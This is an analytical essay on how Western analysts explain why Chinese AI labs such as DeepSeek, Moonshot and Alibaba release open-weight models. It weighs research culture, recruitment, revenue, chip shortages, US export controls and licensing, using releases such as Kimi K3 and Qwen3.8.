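# How Western China analysts explain the openness of Chinese AI labs

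## What Chinese labs publish and what analysts disagree about

Most of China's leading AI developers let anyone download their main models. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Z.ai usually also publish technical reports on how they built them. The leading US labs, including OpenAI and Anthropic, run their best models on their own servers and sell access. Western analysts of China disagree about why the Chinese companies give away something so expensive to make. Their explanations include researchers' habits, commercial motives, the shortage of advanced chips and the Chinese government. The reason affects whether the companies will continue, since one that publishes because it cannot yet serve enough customers itself will probably stop once it can.

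### Open weights, open source and closed models

A language model is, in practical terms, a very large file of numbers called weights or parameters. Training sets these numbers, and they determine what the model produces for a given input. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and adapt. *Beyond DeepSeek*, a Stanford policy brief by Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues (2025), explains that this lets users run the model outside the developer's service and keep control of their data.

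The developer of a closed model keeps the weights. Customers use the model through an app or an API, an interface for sending paid requests to a model on someone else's servers. The developer can raise the price or cut a customer off. Once someone has downloaded an open-weight model, the developer can't do either for that copy, except where it can enforce the licence.

Strictly, open source means releasing the code and training data as well as the weights, which hardly anyone does. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US congressional advisory commission, notes that most of the models it calls open are only open-weight. Chinese usage is looser still. *Some Chinese AI will go closed-source, but not all*, a July 2026 commentary in the Australian Strategic Policy Institute's The Strategist, points out that Chinese does not separate "open source" from "open weight", and that officials apply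 "open source" to data sets, developer tools and even chip designs. *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026), from the Communist Party newspaper's People's Daily Online, does say that for AI models the phrase mainly means open weights. But a Chinese leader who promises "open source" is not necessarily promising to release the weights of a frontier model.

### What came with Kimi K3

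Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up founded in 2023, announced its Kimi K3 model on 16 July 2026. In its launch post, *Kimi K3* (2026), the company offered the model through its own apps and API and promised to release the weights by 27 July. It kept the promise, so it was the only seller for eleven days. The 2.8 trillion weights are a 1.56-terabyte download from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models.

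Moonshot also released a 47-page technical report and a good deal of code. *Kimi K3*, an inventory of the release by Diogenes and Oratis, lists six code repositories under standard permissive licences. They include the low-level routines that run part of the model's arithmetic on chips, a library for spreading the model across many chips, and the sandbox platform Moonshot used when training K3 to act as an agent. K3 wrote two of the repositories, as demonstrations. This is far more than someone needs to use the model, and it helps competitors train their own.

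According to Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review*, Moonshot described how it collected the training data for Kimi K3 but did not release the datasets, so outsiders can run and modify the model but cannot rebuild it from scratch.

K3's licence requires a business that sells access to models as a service, and whose group revenue exceeds $20 million over twelve months, to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before any commercial use (quoted in Willison 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*). K2's licence, a year earlier, only required very large commercial users to display the model's name. Interconnected's *Kimi's Tightrope* calls the new threshold "comically low" because almost every cloud platform that resells models already exceeds it. Companies can still use K3 internally for free. Willison notes approvingly that Moonshot consistently says "open weight" and not "open source".

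K3 is free to download, but Moonshot recommends running it on 64 or more AI chips working together, which most individuals and many firms cannot afford. They rent access instead. Willison found seven providers on OpenRouter, a marketplace for model access, most of which charged Moonshot's own price of $3 per million tokens (word fragments) of input and $15 per million of output. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) stresses that K3, unlike DeepSeek's R1 the year before, was not released as a low-priced substitute for US models.

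K3 is larger and more restricted than most Chinese releases, but otherwise fairly typical. Meinhardt and colleagues compared four leading Chinese model families in December 2025 and found that all four developers had published weights, architecture and code. R1's technical report followed within two days, and K2's within two and a half weeks. Some labs have since published more. *Latest open artifacts (#25)* (Brand and Lambert, 2026) reports that DeepSeek was the first leading lab to publish the internal software it uses to serve its models, and that Xiaomi released some of the practice environments it used for reinforcement learning.

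### From Llama to Kimi K3.1

In October 2022 the US government restricted sales of the most powerful AI chips to China, and a month later OpenAI released ChatGPT. Chinese labs rushed to respond, and many built their first models on Llama, an open-weight model from the US company Meta. The Chinese industry therefore relied on other companies' open models before it supplied its own. Alibaba released its first Qwen model in April 2023, then Qwen2 and Qwen2.5 in 2024.

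DeepSeek, a Hangzhou start-up that grew out of a hedge fund, released R1 on 20 January 2025. R1 is a model that reasons step by step, and its licence allows nearly any use. It performed close enough to the best US systems, at low enough cost, that the chip maker Nvidia suffered the largest one-day loss of market value in US stock market history.

Other labs quickly followed. Alibaba released Qwen3 in April 2025. Baidu opened its Ernie 4.5 models in June, even though its chief executive had been one of China's loudest advocates of proprietary models. Moonshot's K2 and Z.ai's GLM-4.5 came out in July. Labs also loosened their licences over the same period. By September, Qwen had overtaken Llama as the most downloaded model family on Hugging Face.

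Chinese labs' openness is less consistent in 2026. The Strategist reports that ByteDance keeps its flagship image and video models closed. Alibaba withheld the weights of Qwen 3.7, but announced three days after K3's launch that it would open Qwen 3.8. Officials have also become warier. On 16 October the commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft would exempt technology that is already public and simplify licensing for open-source exports. The public consultation ran until 15 November.

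Chinese labs are still releasing open models. In October DeepSeek published V4.1 Flash under the same permissive licence as R1, and in November Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which People's Daily Online calls the largest open model in the world.

### The analysts

A fairly small group of people and institutions does most of the explaining, and they come at it with different training.

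- Matt Sheehan, a senior fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, researches Chinese AI and how Beijing governs it.
- Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, translates Chinese writing about AI in the newsletter ChinAI and studies how technologies spread through economies.
- Kevin Xu writes the newsletter Interconnected. ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek*, an interview, introduces Xu as a former employee of GitHub, the code-sharing site, and the founder of Interconnected Capital, which makes Xu an investor as well as a commentator.
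- The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, approaches the subject through security and trade policy, chip controls included.
- Graham Webster, a research scholar at Stanford, edits DigiChina, which translates and interprets Chinese technology policy, and co-wrote *Beyond DeepSeek*.
- The Jamestown Foundation, also in Washington, publishes *China Brief*, whose contributors work closely from Chinese-language official sources.
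- The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) advises Congress on the security side of the economic relationship. Ngor Luong, the author of *Two Loops*, is a senior policy analyst there.

Analysts' institutional backgrounds slightly affect the explanations they favor. A commission that Congress created to look for security consequences will tend to find a national plan, and someone who has worked in open-source software open-source culture, though both are reasonable things to look for.

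### Science, soft power and strategy

Their explanations fall into three groups. The scientific explanation is that openness comes from researchers, who learned in universities to publish their work and want to get credit for it and have colleagues build on it. The soft-power explanation is that free and capable models earn China goodwill and influence abroad. The strategic explanation is that someone chose openness as a means to an end.

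"Strategy" can refer to a company's plans or a government's. A start-up that gives away its model to undercut a richer rival has a company strategy. Openness is a state strategy only if the Chinese government directs it, or deliberately protects it, for national ends. Writers easily move from one meaning to the other. In *Why Washington fears China's open-source AI*, Chan (2026) refers to "China's open source strategy" while describing what the releases of several competing companies have achieved. Luong writes that China has "opted to go all in" on openness and describes the system as state-directed, but also calls it an open question whether the approach reflects real preference or adaptation to necessity.

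The three accounts can all be true of the same release, because the people involved may want different things. Technicians from Moonshot told The Strategist in May 2026 that the research team favoured openness because of what it let them build, while the marketing team wanted a closed model because it would bring in more revenue. The K3 licence looks like a compromise between the two. An official in Beijing could be pleased with K3 for a third reason: it appeared the day before Xi Jinping opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai with a call for openness. Lim and Wen (2026), in *As US ups stakes on AI, can China win over the world*, say that the prevalence of open Chinese models fits Xi's message, "while not necessarily by geopolitical design". The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026) observes that openness has so far suited both the industry and Beijing.

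Some analysts only list the causes. *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (Kotasthane, Pai and Reddy, 2026), a paper from the Indian think tank Takshashila, offers five factors that reinforce one another, including low training costs, geopolitical prestige and a drive to undermine the revenue of US labs. The list is useful, but it mixes motives with enabling conditions. Low training costs, for example, explain how a lab can afford to give a model away but not why it would want to.

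It also matters which motive is strongest, because each would lead labs to respond differently when circumstances change. If research culture is the main motive, labs should stay open even when openness loses them sales. If business is the main motive, a company should stop releasing its best models openly once it has enough chips and customers of its own. If the state is in charge, all the labs should change course at about the same time when Beijing changes its mind.

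### Motive and benefit

Much of the disagreement comes from inferring intentions from effects. R1 appeared on the day of Donald Trump's inauguration, and some commentators concluded that DeepSeek had timed it to upstage him. Xu dismisses this in *China's Structural Advantage in Open Source AI*, a June 2025 essay in Interconnected. The release also came a week before Chinese New Year, and Chinese engineers want to ship their work before going home for the holiday. The release did cause embarrassment in Washington, but that isn't evidence of why DeepSeek chose the date.

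In the same essay, Xu says openness may have begun as a "defensive business decision" by labs that were behind, since giving a product away is an old way to catch up and wear down the leader's advantage. On this account, the labs only later discovered that openness also attracts academic talent, which produces better models, which attract more talent.

But a benefit of openness can become a motive for it. A manager who notices that openness attracts good recruits, for example, has a new reason to continue. A lab's reasons for still opening its weights may therefore differ from its original ones, and evidence from 2023 does not settle what they are in 2026. Moonshot's reasons changed in this way. Its first Kimi model was closed and, according to *Kimi's Tightrope*, attracted so little interest that the company opened the later ones. By the time of K3, it also had publicity to protect, too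 few chips to meet demand, and other companies willing to serve the model.

### Four kinds of evidence

Analysts draw on what the labs say, on official texts, on adoption figures, and on what labs and officials do when openness becomes costly.

Founders' interviews and company posts show how a lab wants recruits, customers and investors to see it. They are informative, particularly if they date from before the lab was famous. But saying that openness is a matter of principle also helps a lab recruit, and Moonshot's two teams show that a lab may not have a single view.

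Official texts show what the government will endorse in public, and sometimes when it began doing so. The slogan Xi used in Shanghai, "open source and openness", first appeared in a 2017 plan, before the current kind of language model existed. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, therefore warns against treating it as a ruling on model weights, and notes that Xi also demanded security and control in the same speech. Such texts can show that Beijing approves of openness in general, but not that its approval led to any particular release.

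Adoption figures are the most quoted evidence but the weakest evidence of motive, because even a perfect count would show only that openness worked, not that anyone planned it. They also don't measure reach very well. Meinhardt and colleagues put Chinese developers at 17.1% of Hugging Face downloads in the year to August 2025, just ahead of US developers at 15.8%. Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026) cites a Hugging Face figure of 41% for the past year. The growth is hard to dispute, but downloads don't show how many people use a model, and nobody can count what people run on their own machines. People's Daily Online reports that Chinese models handled 119.1 trillion tokens on OpenRouter in one November week. That is about 17 trillion a day, against more than 500 trillion a day used in China, so OpenRouter covers only a small part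 of the market.

Conduct under pressure is better evidence because it requires giving something up. When Alibaba kept the strongest version of Qwen 3.6 for its own API earlier in 2026, it gave up some goodwill for the chance of revenue. Webster reads this as a business decision by a company that needs customers for its large cloud service. Official restraint is also evidence. Webster reasons that Beijing could have blocked K3 and did not, so officials must have found the risk acceptable. This shows that they tolerated K3, but not that they directed it. Even conduct that involves a sacrifice can have more than one explanation. According to The Strategist, Alibaba promised to open Qwen 3.8 probably because Xi had just called for openness. Webster points out that Alibaba, like Moonshot, also sought a share of the revenue from outside companies that serve the model, as one would expect if it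 had simply found a better way to charge.

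## Why the labs publish: research culture, recruitment and revenue

Kevin Xu of Interconnected has given the fullest version of the scientific explanation, in several pieces since January 2025. It relies on business reasons much more than the word "scientific" suggests.

### Xu's account

In a January 2025 post, Xu argued that DeepSeek benefited from having no business model. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, had pitched it to venture capitalists as pure research into artificial general intelligence, and they turned him down. His hedge fund, High-Flyer, paid for the lab instead and gave it the 10,000 Nvidia chips the fund had bought for trading. At most labs, the sales team and the researchers compete for chips, because a chip serving customers can't run an experiment. DeepSeek had no revenue targets, so its researchers avoided that competition and the lab could publish as much as it liked.

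This explains DeepSeek's openness quite well but hardly explains why the other labs are open. Xu agrees, and told ChinaTalk that most people should pause before generalizing from DeepSeek. Moonshot and Alibaba, for example, have investors who expect revenue.

Xu argues in the June 2025 Interconnected essay that those labs opened their models defensively, much as Meta had done with Llama, and then found that openness attracted academics, because a lab with corporate money can pay them an industry salary and still let them publish. Better models also bring in more outside developers, which gives the lab another reason to stay open. Xu thinks this way of recruiting works especially well in China because academics there often need practical results as well as papers to win promotion. Zhejiang University, where Liang studied, requires researchers seeking promotion to spend time at companies the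 university has invested in.

*Chinese Open Source* (Xu, 2026) traces this openness back two decades. In 2008 Alibaba began replacing expensive IBM and Oracle systems with open-source software and cheap servers. Most Chinese companies then used open-source software but contributed little to it. In 2014 volunteers founded Kaiyuanshe, the "Open Source Society", which taught developers how to run a public project. By the mid-2010s start-ups such as PingCAP were building open software for users worldwide. Many of their engineers shared what Xu calls an "open source ethos", a mixture of generosity and a wish to impress Western engineers who assumed that Chinese software was copied. According to Xu, the government took an interest only in 2021, after most of this had happened.

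One episode resembles the current situation more than the others. Alibaba's financial affiliate Ant owned a database called OceanBase, which broke the record on an industry benchmark in 2019. OceanBase was closed, and PingCAP's open database was attracting more users. Ant spun OceanBase off in 2020, and it went open source the next year in order to compete. (Xu used to work for PingCAP, and discloses it.)

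Xu shows that China had a culture that could have produced DeepSeek, but doesn't connect that culture to any particular decision. Xu asks whether Liang or Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, ever attended the community's events, but doesn't answer the question.

Research culture also doesn't explain the difference from the United States, where researchers learn the same habits at similar universities. Google, for example, published the transformer, the design behind modern language models. Tiezhen Wang worked with Chinese labs for Hugging Face. In the Differentiated Understanding podcast interview *China's open-source ecosystem and the future of AI bootstrapping*, Wang says he thinks researchers at the leading US labs may still want to publish, but their employers don't let them because research and business have become so closely linked. If so, researchers in both countries want much the same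 thing, and the remaining question is why Chinese managers let them publish.

### How publishing brings in researchers

Managers agree partly because they need staff. According to Wang, university computer scientists have to let others check their results, which usually means releasing code and models. Their papers carry their names, and they keep this publication record when they change jobs. A researcher who joins a closed company may earn ten times as much but stops adding to that record, because the company decides what its staff can publish. Wang says that going back to academia is impossible after five years. Researchers at an open lab can earn the higher salary and continue to publish.

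In Cognitive Revolution's October 2025 interview *China's AI Upstarts*, Li Zixuan, who manages Z.ai's overseas API business, says that companies hiring researchers look for papers, code on GitHub and competition results. According to Wang, companies found it hard to attract the best people without open releases, however much they paid. Some that kept their best models closed released lesser ones as a kind of perk for researchers.

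The last step in the argument is that better applicants lead to better models. Li says many of Z.ai's researchers are still working on PhDs and treat its GLM models as their biggest achievement, so they don't put their own research first. At DeepSeek, one young researcher had the original idea for multi-head latent attention, a technique that cuts the memory a model needs for part of its work to 5–13% of the usual amount. DeepSeek published the technique, and Wang says Moonshot and Z.ai have since built models on similar designs.

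Each step is plausible, but most of the evidence comes from insiders, and none of it compares applications to open and closed labs. Pay could explain much of the recruiting success. Xu told ChinaTalk that many engineers will accept less money from a more open company, but Fortune (2025) reported that DeepSeek paid on the scale of ByteDance, TikTok's owner. Li says that big companies such as ByteDance and Alibaba get first choice of candidates because they can pay more, and Xu calls ByteDance a "hold out" from the open approach. Crediting researchers in publications also shows competitors whom to hire. Xu understood in early 2025 that Xiaomi had poached one of the DeepSeek V3 paper's key authors.

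Recruitment also explains technical reports better than it explains open weights. Researchers get credit for a paper whether or not anyone can download the model, although other researchers will trust the results more if they can run the model.

### What Liang said in 2024

Liang explained DeepSeek's reasons for publishing in July 2024, six months before R1 made the company famous, in an interview with the Chinese outlet Waves that ChinaTalk translated. Asked how a business could protect itself if it gave its innovations away, he replied that keeping a disruptive technology closed gives only temporary protection, since even OpenAI could not stop others from catching up. He said DeepSeek's protection was a team that kept learning. DeepSeek lost nothing by publishing, he said, and engineers get a sense of accomplishment when others follow their work. He called open source "more of a cultural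 behavior than a commercial one". He also said DeepSeek would not later close its models, as OpenAI had, because a strong technical ecosystem mattered more.

Much of this is still a commercial argument. A company gives up little by publishing if secrecy would protect it only briefly. Liang also hoped that other companies would build products on DeepSeek's models, leaving DeepSeek free to do research. National pride was another motive, as he wanted Chinese engineers to originate technology after decades of following others.

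Liang said that openness has a "cultural attraction". But when the interviewer asked how a lab that avoided publicity could remain the top choice for talented people, he said they came because DeepSeek was working on the hardest problems, and didn't mention openness.

Liang's testimony is good evidence of how he justified the policy at the time, but weaker evidence that these reasons were decisive. He gave them before R1's success, so he didn't invent them to fit it. But Xu says that Liang's rare interviews are always also recruiting pitches, since bigger companies can probably offer more money. And if DeepSeek really lost nothing by being open, as Liang said, the policy had not yet shown whether he would keep to his principles at a loss.

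Liang has kept his word so far. DeepSeek released R1 under the permissive MIT licence and was still using that licence in October 2026. When Wang asked the team why they had chosen it for R1, they said they wanted others to be able to train models on R1's output. ChinaTalk argued in early 2025 that people should take DeepSeek's principles at face value, because the company behaved so unlike a government-backed one. That is a reasonable argument against the theory that DeepSeek is a front for the state. But Liang could act on his principles because a hedge fund was paying for the work, and his testimony can't explain why companies that had to earn money made the same choice.

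### From fame to sales

Before R1, many Chinese executives thought it absurd to spend tens of millions on a model and then give it away. Baidu's founder, Robin Li, called open source an "IQ tax", in effect a charge for being foolish. Wang says companies tended to release models that weren't very good and keep the good ones private.

According to Li Zixuan, Z.ai kept its flagship model closed in 2024. The company then learned from R1 that a lab could become famous for an open model and still earn money from its API. Li compared this to enlarging a cake before taking a bite.

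The first commercial benefit of openness is publicity. Wang says that Moonshot used to spend tens of millions of yuan a year on advertising, and that most of the users it attracted soon left. A high benchmark score is better publicity, and the money is spent on the model instead of on ads. Attention abroad also helps labs in China, because Chinese technology media follow what well-known people in Silicon Valley say about Chinese models. Li adds that Chinese corporate customers care about a company's global reputation.

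Foreign customers also have to trust the product. Li says US companies won't accept Z.ai's API because they need their data to stay in the United States. They might use Z.ai's GLM model, but only because its open weights let them run it on their own chips or use it through an American host.

Finally, the developer has to sell something that the free download lacks. When customers ask what Z.ai's paid service adds, as they often do, Li cites faster output, built-in search and other tools, and a subscription that lets programmers stop worrying about how many tokens they use. Z.ai had more overseas users in India than in any other country, but the United States generated about half of its overseas revenue. The Americans who pay Z.ai directly are presumably individual developers more often than large companies.

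Li's account is fairly credible because it is slightly unflattering, with a manager admitting that the company copied a competitor. Li did first name contributing to research as the top priority. But research culture alone is not enough to make a lab open. Z.ai grew out of a laboratory at Tsinghua University and built a search engine for academic papers before it built language models, yet it kept its flagship closed in 2024.

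Moonshot changed course for similar reasons. The Wire China (2025) reports that the company began releasing its models after DeepSeek's success. This didn't revive its Kimi chatbot app, which once had more than 20 million monthly users but was down to about 9 million by the end of 2025, according to Sacra, an investment research firm. But Moonshot did find other customers. Its overseas revenue overtook domestic revenue in February 2026, and its total revenue reached an annual rate of $300 million in June.

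This helps to explain why Moonshot's researchers and its marketing team disagreed about openness. The Strategist heard marketing's position from technicians, and the marketing team might have put it differently. Marketing had a weak case for closing the Kimi models while hardly anyone would pay for a closed one, but that case gets stronger as the models improve.

### Licences and investors

Success also meant that other companies' free use of the models cost the labs more. Wang compares this to a long-standing problem for open-source databases, where a developer pays for the engineering and a cloud company sells the result without paying the developer. According to Wang, Moonshot was the first Chinese lab to respond by restricting commercial use, and MiniMax was next, with stricter terms. Wang expects a standard compromise within a year or two.

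Kimi K3's licence requires almost any company that sells access to the model to make a deal with Moonshot, in an attempt to earn money from a model that others can run. Investors give Moonshot a reason to seek that revenue. The Decoder, citing Bloomberg, reported in July 2026 that Moonshot planned to go public in as little as six months, and Sacra says it was aiming for $2 billion in annualized revenue by the end of the year. But Moonshot had too few chips to serve everyone who wanted K3, so it could not simply keep the model to itself.

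The licence also makes it easier for the US government to stop American companies from hosting Kimi models. Interconnected points out that US hosts could previously download a Kimi model without dealing with Moonshot, and that American courts might not let the government stop them. A contract with a Chinese company is a transaction, which the government can block much more easily.

Pressure from shareholders doesn't always lead a lab to close its models. MiniMax is already a public company, and Wang says it still releases its best models openly.

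### Alibaba's reversal

The cultural explanation is harder to apply to Alibaba, because free models can bring customers to its large cloud business. ChinaTalk wrote in early 2025 that Alibaba gave Qwen models away and earned money by selling their users API access, cloud services and computing power. The free models were popular. Hugging Face's *The Future of the Global Open-Source AI Ecosystem* counted more than 113,000 models built on Qwen by mid-2025, compared with 27,000 for Llama.

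Sources disagree about when Alibaba began to hold its best models back. *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, dates this to late 2025. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*, from the same publisher, says that the Max models, Alibaba's top tier, were closed from the start of the line in January 2025. The earlier date is probably right for the Max line, because iFeng's *阿里正式开放Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B模型权重* (2026) calls Qwen3.8 the first model of that class with open weights. Late 2025 may be when the Max models pulled clearly ahead of the open ones. Alibaba therefore did not close an open product. It added a paid tier above its free models, kept it closed for a year and a half, and then opened it in the summer of 2026:

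- On 19 July, Alibaba previewed Qwen3.8 at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, as Quartz (2026) reported, and promised open weights "soon".
- On 3 August it launched Qwen3.8-Max through its API and said that the weights would follow the next week, according to Zhang (2026), in *Alibaba, MiniMax to open-source new AI models*.
- Late on 12 August it released the weights, 2.4 trillion of them.
- On 14 August it released Qwen3.8-27B, which is small enough to run on a consumer graphics card.

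Alibaba was therefore the only seller of the finished Max model for nine days, slightly less time than Moonshot had with K3. It charged overseas customers $2 per million input tokens and $6 per million output tokens, well below Moonshot's prices for K3. iFeng reports that the version on Alibaba's own cloud also has several features for commercial use that the open model lacks.

The two releases may not have the same licence. TMTPost's *阿里开源Qwen3.8，千问大模型全球下载超30亿次* says that the models released on 14 August use Apache 2.0, which lets anyone sell access without paying the developer. It mentions the Max weights separately and doesn't state their terms. Apache 2.0 would not entitle Alibaba to the share of outside hosts' revenue that Webster says it wanted, so Alibaba probably uses a more restrictive licence for Max or relies on separate agreements.

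Webster attributes the closed period to the needs of Alibaba's cloud business, which fits the company's practice of giving away small models and charging for the large one. The dates fit The Strategist's explanation that Xi Jinping's call for openness led to the reopening. Xi spoke on 17 July, and Alibaba made its promise two days later at the same conference.

But Moonshot had announced K3 the day before Xi spoke, so the dates fit a commercial response just as well. The Decoder thought Alibaba was probably trying, in part, to disrupt K3's momentum. While the Max models were closed, Moonshot and Z.ai had been taking turns at the top of the open-weight rankings, a position that attracts developers. A closed Qwen3.8 would also have had to compete on price with a strong model that any host could offer. Yicai's *阿里巴巴宣布开源Qwen3.8系列模型* (2026) links to an earlier article making the point that capable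 open alternatives make it hard for closed providers to keep API prices high. Ant had faced a similar problem with OceanBase.

Alibaba also risks less than a start-up when it opens a large model. Few customers can run a model with 2.4 trillion weights on their own machines, so many will have to rent computing power, and some will rent it from Alibaba.

Xi's speech applied to ByteDance as much as to Alibaba, but later in July The Strategist still listed ByteDance's flagship image and video models as closed. Li said in October 2025 that ByteDance dominated API sales in China, so it had less need than Alibaba to win developers by giving models away. Competition is therefore the likelier reason for Alibaba's decision, though the speech may well have influenced when and where the company announced it.

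## Chip shortages, US export controls and adoption by industry

Alibaba can choose between selling access to a model itself and letting others run it. DeepSeek and Moonshot have less choice, because they lack the chips to serve everyone who wants their models. Some analysts think this shortage, which US export controls made worse, explains much of Chinese labs' openness. Cheung and Wang (2026) make the case most fully in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, an August article for the Jamestown Foundation's China Brief. They say Beijing is betting on open weights because China lags the United States in computing power.

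### How large the shortage is

Cheung and Wang report that Liang Wenfeng told investors in May that China had only 5% of US compute, which put it two years behind. Their source is a text on GitHub, and they don't explain how he reached the figure.

They also compare AI spending in 2025, which was at least $350 billion for the four largest US technology companies and under $40 billion for their Chinese counterparts. These figures come from Luong, who took them from Bloomberg Intelligence. In a footnote, Luong lists the Chinese companies as Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu, SenseTime and Kingsoft Cloud, which leaves out ByteDance, and also gives a Bank of America estimate of $98 billion for China. The US companies therefore spent about nine times as much by the first estimate and less than four times as much by the second. The gap in training compute is clearer. By Luong's figures, xAI used about 33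 times as much compute to train Grok 4 as Alibaba used for Qwen3-Max.

US controls are only one reason Chinese labs are short of good chips. According to *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI Industry?* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026), Beijing discouraged its labs from buying Nvidia's H200 when Washington allowed limited sales, to push them towards Chinese chips. Some capacity also sits idle. Luong notes that data centres in Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia, where local governments subsidize the electricity, were running at only 20–30% of capacity.

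### Letting others run the model

After R1 came out, DeepSeek's service suffered widespread outages and the company stopped accepting new users. DeepSeek blamed cyberattacks, but a shortage of computing capacity was far more likely the cause, according to CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* (March 2025).

Open weights ease the effect of Chinese labs' chip shortages because other companies can run the models for users. Shao and Graylin (2026) say in *Has the AI race shifted from U.S. vs China, to open vs closed?* that Chinese labs relied on overseas cloud providers to do much of this. The labs became known abroad while Western companies paid for the hardware.

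But the host also keeps what customers pay, unless the lab negotiates a share, as Moonshot has tried to do with K3. A lab could also stay closed and get help with serving by licensing its weights privately to a few cloud companies. Anthropic, for example, sells Claude through Amazon and Google. This would be harder for a Chinese lab, because many Western customers want to inspect a Chinese model or run it themselves. Still, the chip shortage is a better explanation for why a lab wants other companies to run its model than for why it lets everyone download it.

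### Outside developers and Chinese chips

Cheung and Wang also argue that China makes up for its lack of hardware by letting developers around the world improve its models. Luong gives two examples. In late 2025 the most downloaded model on Hugging Face was a small video-captioning model that ByteDance had built from one of Alibaba's. DeepSeek built a small reasoning model from a Qwen model, and said its version could outperform OpenAI's o1-mini.

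In both cases the borrower saved the cost of training a model from scratch. But this helped Alibaba improve Qwen only where it could learn from what the others published, and ByteDance is a competitor. Sharing probably saves compute across the Chinese industry as a whole. It also helps American labs, and CSIS suggested that they could benefit more than Chinese labs from DeepSeek's published techniques because they could apply them to far more chips. This weakens the argument that openness is a national answer to the chip shortage.

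Openness could also benefit Chinese chipmakers. Developers write most AI software for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, which already solves many of the hard problems of running a model across thousands of small processors. A rival chip needs equally good software. Cheung and Wang say published weights let Chinese chipmakers optimize for a leading model directly. They quote Liang saying that Chinese products are "rapidly dismantling" Nvidia's advantage, although production is limited and it takes four Huawei chips to match one of Nvidia's.

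CSIS was less optimistic about Huawei's software in early 2025. Its industry sources said DeepSeek had tested the software, judged it very negatively and expected it to take years to become a real alternative. But CSIS thought DeepSeek had the technical skill and the following among open-source developers to get others working on the software. Hsu's *America's AI Debate Keeps Returning to the Same Key Question* also connects open models with an all-Chinese set of chips and software, as export controls push Chinese firms towards domestic suppliers.

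Huawei could presumably get DeepSeek's weights by asking for them. Publication therefore matters more to smaller chipmakers and independent programmers, who can then work on a model without negotiating with its developer. Any benefit to the lab comes years later, as better or cheaper chips, so the prospect of those chips is a good reason for the government to favour openness but a weak one for a start-up to choose it.

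### US law and published weights

Cheung and Wang say that Washington "currently has no legal tool for controlling model weights". The Biden administration came closest in January 2025, with a rule that required a licence to export the weights of advanced closed models. The rule exempted published weights because, according to the Commerce Department, the benefits of allowing publication "currently outweigh the risks" (quoted in *The Open Weight Paradox*). The Trump administration rescinded the rule two days before it was due to take effect.

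US export controls are poorly suited to restricting Americans' use of Chinese models, because an American who downloads one is importing it. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the export rules also exempt software that is already widely disseminated, and that the main sanctions law bars controls on "informational materials".

The government has since stretched these powers to restrict closed models. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models. Anthropic could not separate foreign users quickly enough, so it switched the models off for everyone. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls the step unprecedented and reports that a customer sued. The department soon exempted some trusted users of Mythos, and Graylin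 and Rosenwasser say that it reversed the ban on Fable. The order took effect quickly because one American company controlled all access to the models, which no company can do once thousands of people have copied a model's weights.

Washington can still pressure companies. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department considered adding several Chinese labs to its Entity List in 2025, which would "effectively cut off U.S. access without a license". Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that the administration also considered letting US companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches. In 2026 the administration debated sanctions and trade bans but backed off for the time being after Silicon Valley objected, according to The Decoder's *Silicon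 Valley's rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*.

The Entity List is unlikely to do what Axios's source expects. Luong mentions that Z.ai has been on the list since January 2025, but Z.ai kept publishing its models and selling to American customers. The list mainly restricts what Americans can send to a company, and downloading a company's model doesn't involve sending it anything.

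A direct ban would raise other problems. The Atlantic Council asks how it would apply to an American company running a Chinese model on its own servers, or to a Chinese model that a US start-up had improved. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on China found in a joint November report that much American use of these models is hard to track. A bill that advanced in September takes the milder approach of promoting American open models and publicizing the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

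Cheung and Wang are right that the United States has no established way to control weights once a lab has published them, but it has several ways to hinder companies that host or sell the models. The legal gap also can't explain why the labs first released their weights, because the Chinese legal scholars whom Cheung and Wang cite as having noticed it were writing in 2026, after the labs had started doing so.

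### Factories, robots and data

Luong focuses more on what happens after a model is released. *Two Loops* describes a digital loop and a physical one. In the digital loop, developers download open models, adapt them and publish the results for others to build on. In the physical loop, factories, logistics firms and robot makers use small, specialized versions of the models, and data from their machines improves later models. Luong expects China to gain more from this than any other country because its manufacturing base is unmatched.

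Luong gives fairly good evidence for the digital loop. In late 2025, developers were uploading adapted versions of Chinese models to Hugging Face nearly twice as often as adapted versions of US models. Some of these adaptations are for robotics, such as the robot-control model that the Shanghai AI Lab built from a small Qwen model.

The evidence for the physical loop is much thinner. Luong describes a factory in Guangdong where high-definition cameras and AI improved quality inspection, which cut equipment repair rates by 20% and saved more than 1 million yuan ($140,000) a year. But Luong doesn't say that the factory used an open model or that its data went to anyone who trains models. A factory can use its own data to improve its inspection system, but the claim that this also leads to better general models is an inference.

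There is reason to doubt this, because Luong calls the data "proprietary" and a manufacturer has little reason to give such data to Alibaba or DeepSeek. A lab also can't see what people do with a model they have downloaded, but if it sells access through an API, it at least receives their requests. A lab that mainly wanted data would therefore do better to keep its model closed.

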